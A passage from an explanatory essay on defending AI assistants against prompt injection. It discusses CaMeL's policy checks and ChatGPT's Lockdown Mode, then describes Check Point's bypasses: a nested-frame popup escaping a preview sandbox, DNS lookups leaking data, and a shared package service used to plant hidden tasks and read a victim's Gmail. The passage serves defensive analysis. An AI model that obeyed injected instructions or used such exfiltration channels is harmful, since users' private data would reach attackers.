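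Ordinary software could write the important part of the message instead. In the employee's case, it could state that a file restricted to the personnel department is about to go to an address outside the company. CaMeL's interpreter already holds both facts. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that tracking data like this could make human checks more efficient and effective, since the application would ask only about transfers that break a rule. People would get fewer requests, and each would be easier to judge, but none of these studies tested whether they would then make better decisions.

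### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI applied the principle to ChatGPT with Lockdown Mode, which it introduced for organisations in February 2026 and extended to personal accounts in June. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the mode as an optional setting that "deterministically disables" features an attacker could use to get data out. OpenAI intends the mode for people who handle sensitive information, such as executives, and says most users do not need it.

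Lockdown Mode limits ChatGPT's web browsing to copies of pages that OpenAI has already stored, so browsing sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network. According to OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, the setting also turns off deep research, agent mode and file downloads. ChatGPT may not display images in ordinary answers, and users cannot give network access to code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing workspace.

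Lockdown Mode targets the way stolen data gets out, an approach Willison welcomed because it does not rely on the model to recognise an attack. It does not try to stop injection, so hidden instructions in a stored page or an uploaded file can still reach the model and distort its answer.

With the setting on, memory and file uploads still work, and network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, is unaffected. In company-managed workspaces, administrators decide which connected apps remain available. OpenAI advises them against allowing any action that changes data unless they can confirm that an attacker would not see the result. In the Gemini calendar flaw, for example, other participants could read the event that Gemini created.

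Researchers at the security company Check Point found a way for data to leave ChatGPT that Lockdown Mode had not blocked. ChatGPT can display a preview of a web page it has written. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* explains that OpenAI ran these previews in a sandbox, which kept the page away from the user's login data and asked for approval before the page contacted outside sites. OpenAI had blocked the page's command for opening popup windows, but the sandbox's permissions still allowed popups and let them run outside the sandbox.

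The researchers nested a second frame inside the page. The frame had its own copy of the command, which OpenAI had not blocked, so it could open a window without any of the restrictions. The attack could start from a malicious prompt, a shared chat or a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that anyone can configure and share. Whoever makes a custom GPT writes its standing instructions, so opening a malicious one in effect lets the attacker take the developer's place.

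In a browser, the user had to open the preview, according to *Личные данные пользователей ChatGPT могли утекать даже без их участия*, a report in the Russian technology press. Clubic's *Même avec son mode de verrouillage activé, ChatGPT laissait fuiter des conversations* reports that the older desktop program, ChatGPT Classic, opened the window automatically, so chatting with the malicious GPT was enough to send the user's messages to the attacker. The window could also show a fake update that offered malware, but the user would have had to click to download it.

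On 18 September 2026, OpenAI removed the two sandbox permissions that allowed the technique. Check Point's researchers repeated their test and confirmed that the technique no longer worked.

### Whether the bypass refutes the principle

The bypass does not contradict the principle, because Lockdown Mode had left one way to exfiltrate data. The repair gives the principle some support, because once OpenAI had removed the permissions, the attacker could not bring back the popup by rewording the prompt.

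If every failure counts as an incomplete implementation, though, no failure can count against the principle. A better test is whether a competent developer can find and close all the exits in a large product. The evidence from ChatGPT is discouraging, because Check Point reported three unexpected exits in 2026, including the popup.

The first flaw was in the environment where ChatGPT runs code, which was supposed to be isolated from the internet. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) showed that a single malicious prompt could leak messages and uploaded files through a hidden path out of that environment. TechRadar's *A hard truth for the AI era* identifies the path as DNS, the system that finds a website's numerical address from its name. A program that cannot open any website may still be able to look up a name, and if the name contains a secret,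 the lookup can send that secret to whoever runs the domain. OpenAI patched the flaw in February.

The second, which Check Point Research published in September, needed no connection to the public internet. Each user's code ran in a separate sandbox, but all the sandboxes could reach the same internal service for software packages. ETN's *ChatGPT:stä löytyi vakava tietoturva-aukko* explains that one account could write to the service's metadata and another could read it. In a test, an attacker used this to send a hidden task to the victim's session and receive information from the victim's Gmail account. The only visible sign was a small notice that ChatGPT had used Gmail. OpenAI has since withdrawn the service.

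These exits have different causes, and a developer could not have found them by listing the assistant's features. Lockdown Mode turns off features OpenAI knows to be risky, so it does not cover any it has overlooked. Blocking all outgoing traffic and then allowing a few necessary routes is safer, because an overlooked route stays closed. An allowed route can still be dangerous, though. The package service was a necessary internal route, and it was dangerous because two users shared it.

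The three findings also came from a skilled team looking for exactly this kind of flaw, so they show that the exits existed but not that criminals had found them. Each fix also made the attacker's search longer. The principle is a sound way to design an assistant, but a claim that a particular product has closed every exit is about as doubtful as any other claim that software has no bugs.

### What the restrictions cost

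Lockdown Mode disables many of the ChatGPT features that go beyond basic chat. OpenAI lets personal users turn it off for a single chat, which makes it more convenient but relies on them to know which chats are safe. If someone turns it off to research a topic on the web and then uploads a confidential file to the same chat, an attacker could again be able to steal the file's contents.

CaMeL's seven-point loss on AgentDojo, which looks much smaller, doesn't include the work of writing policies. Someone has to decide which suppliers may receive which files, keep the list current, and write a rule for every tool the assistant can use. A policy that is too strict interrupts the employee with refusals, but loosening it too far lets the wrong file through. CaMeLoT can use a language model to translate rules from plain English. It then checks that each rule is well formed and refers to real tools,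 but it cannot confirm that the rule means what the company intended.

These designs make an assistant lose more usefulness when outside text has to determine what it does next. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect an email assistant to lose little from a fixed plan, because its sequence of actions seldom needs to depend on what a stranger has written. An agent that explores a database loses more, because it can no longer look at one result before choosing the next query. A coding assistant that is supposed to follow notes in a project's files is even harder to restrict.

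Users can reduce this drawback by making more specific requests. If the employee names the price list and types the supplier's address, the assistant can do the task without reading the email, so the hidden text never reaches either model.
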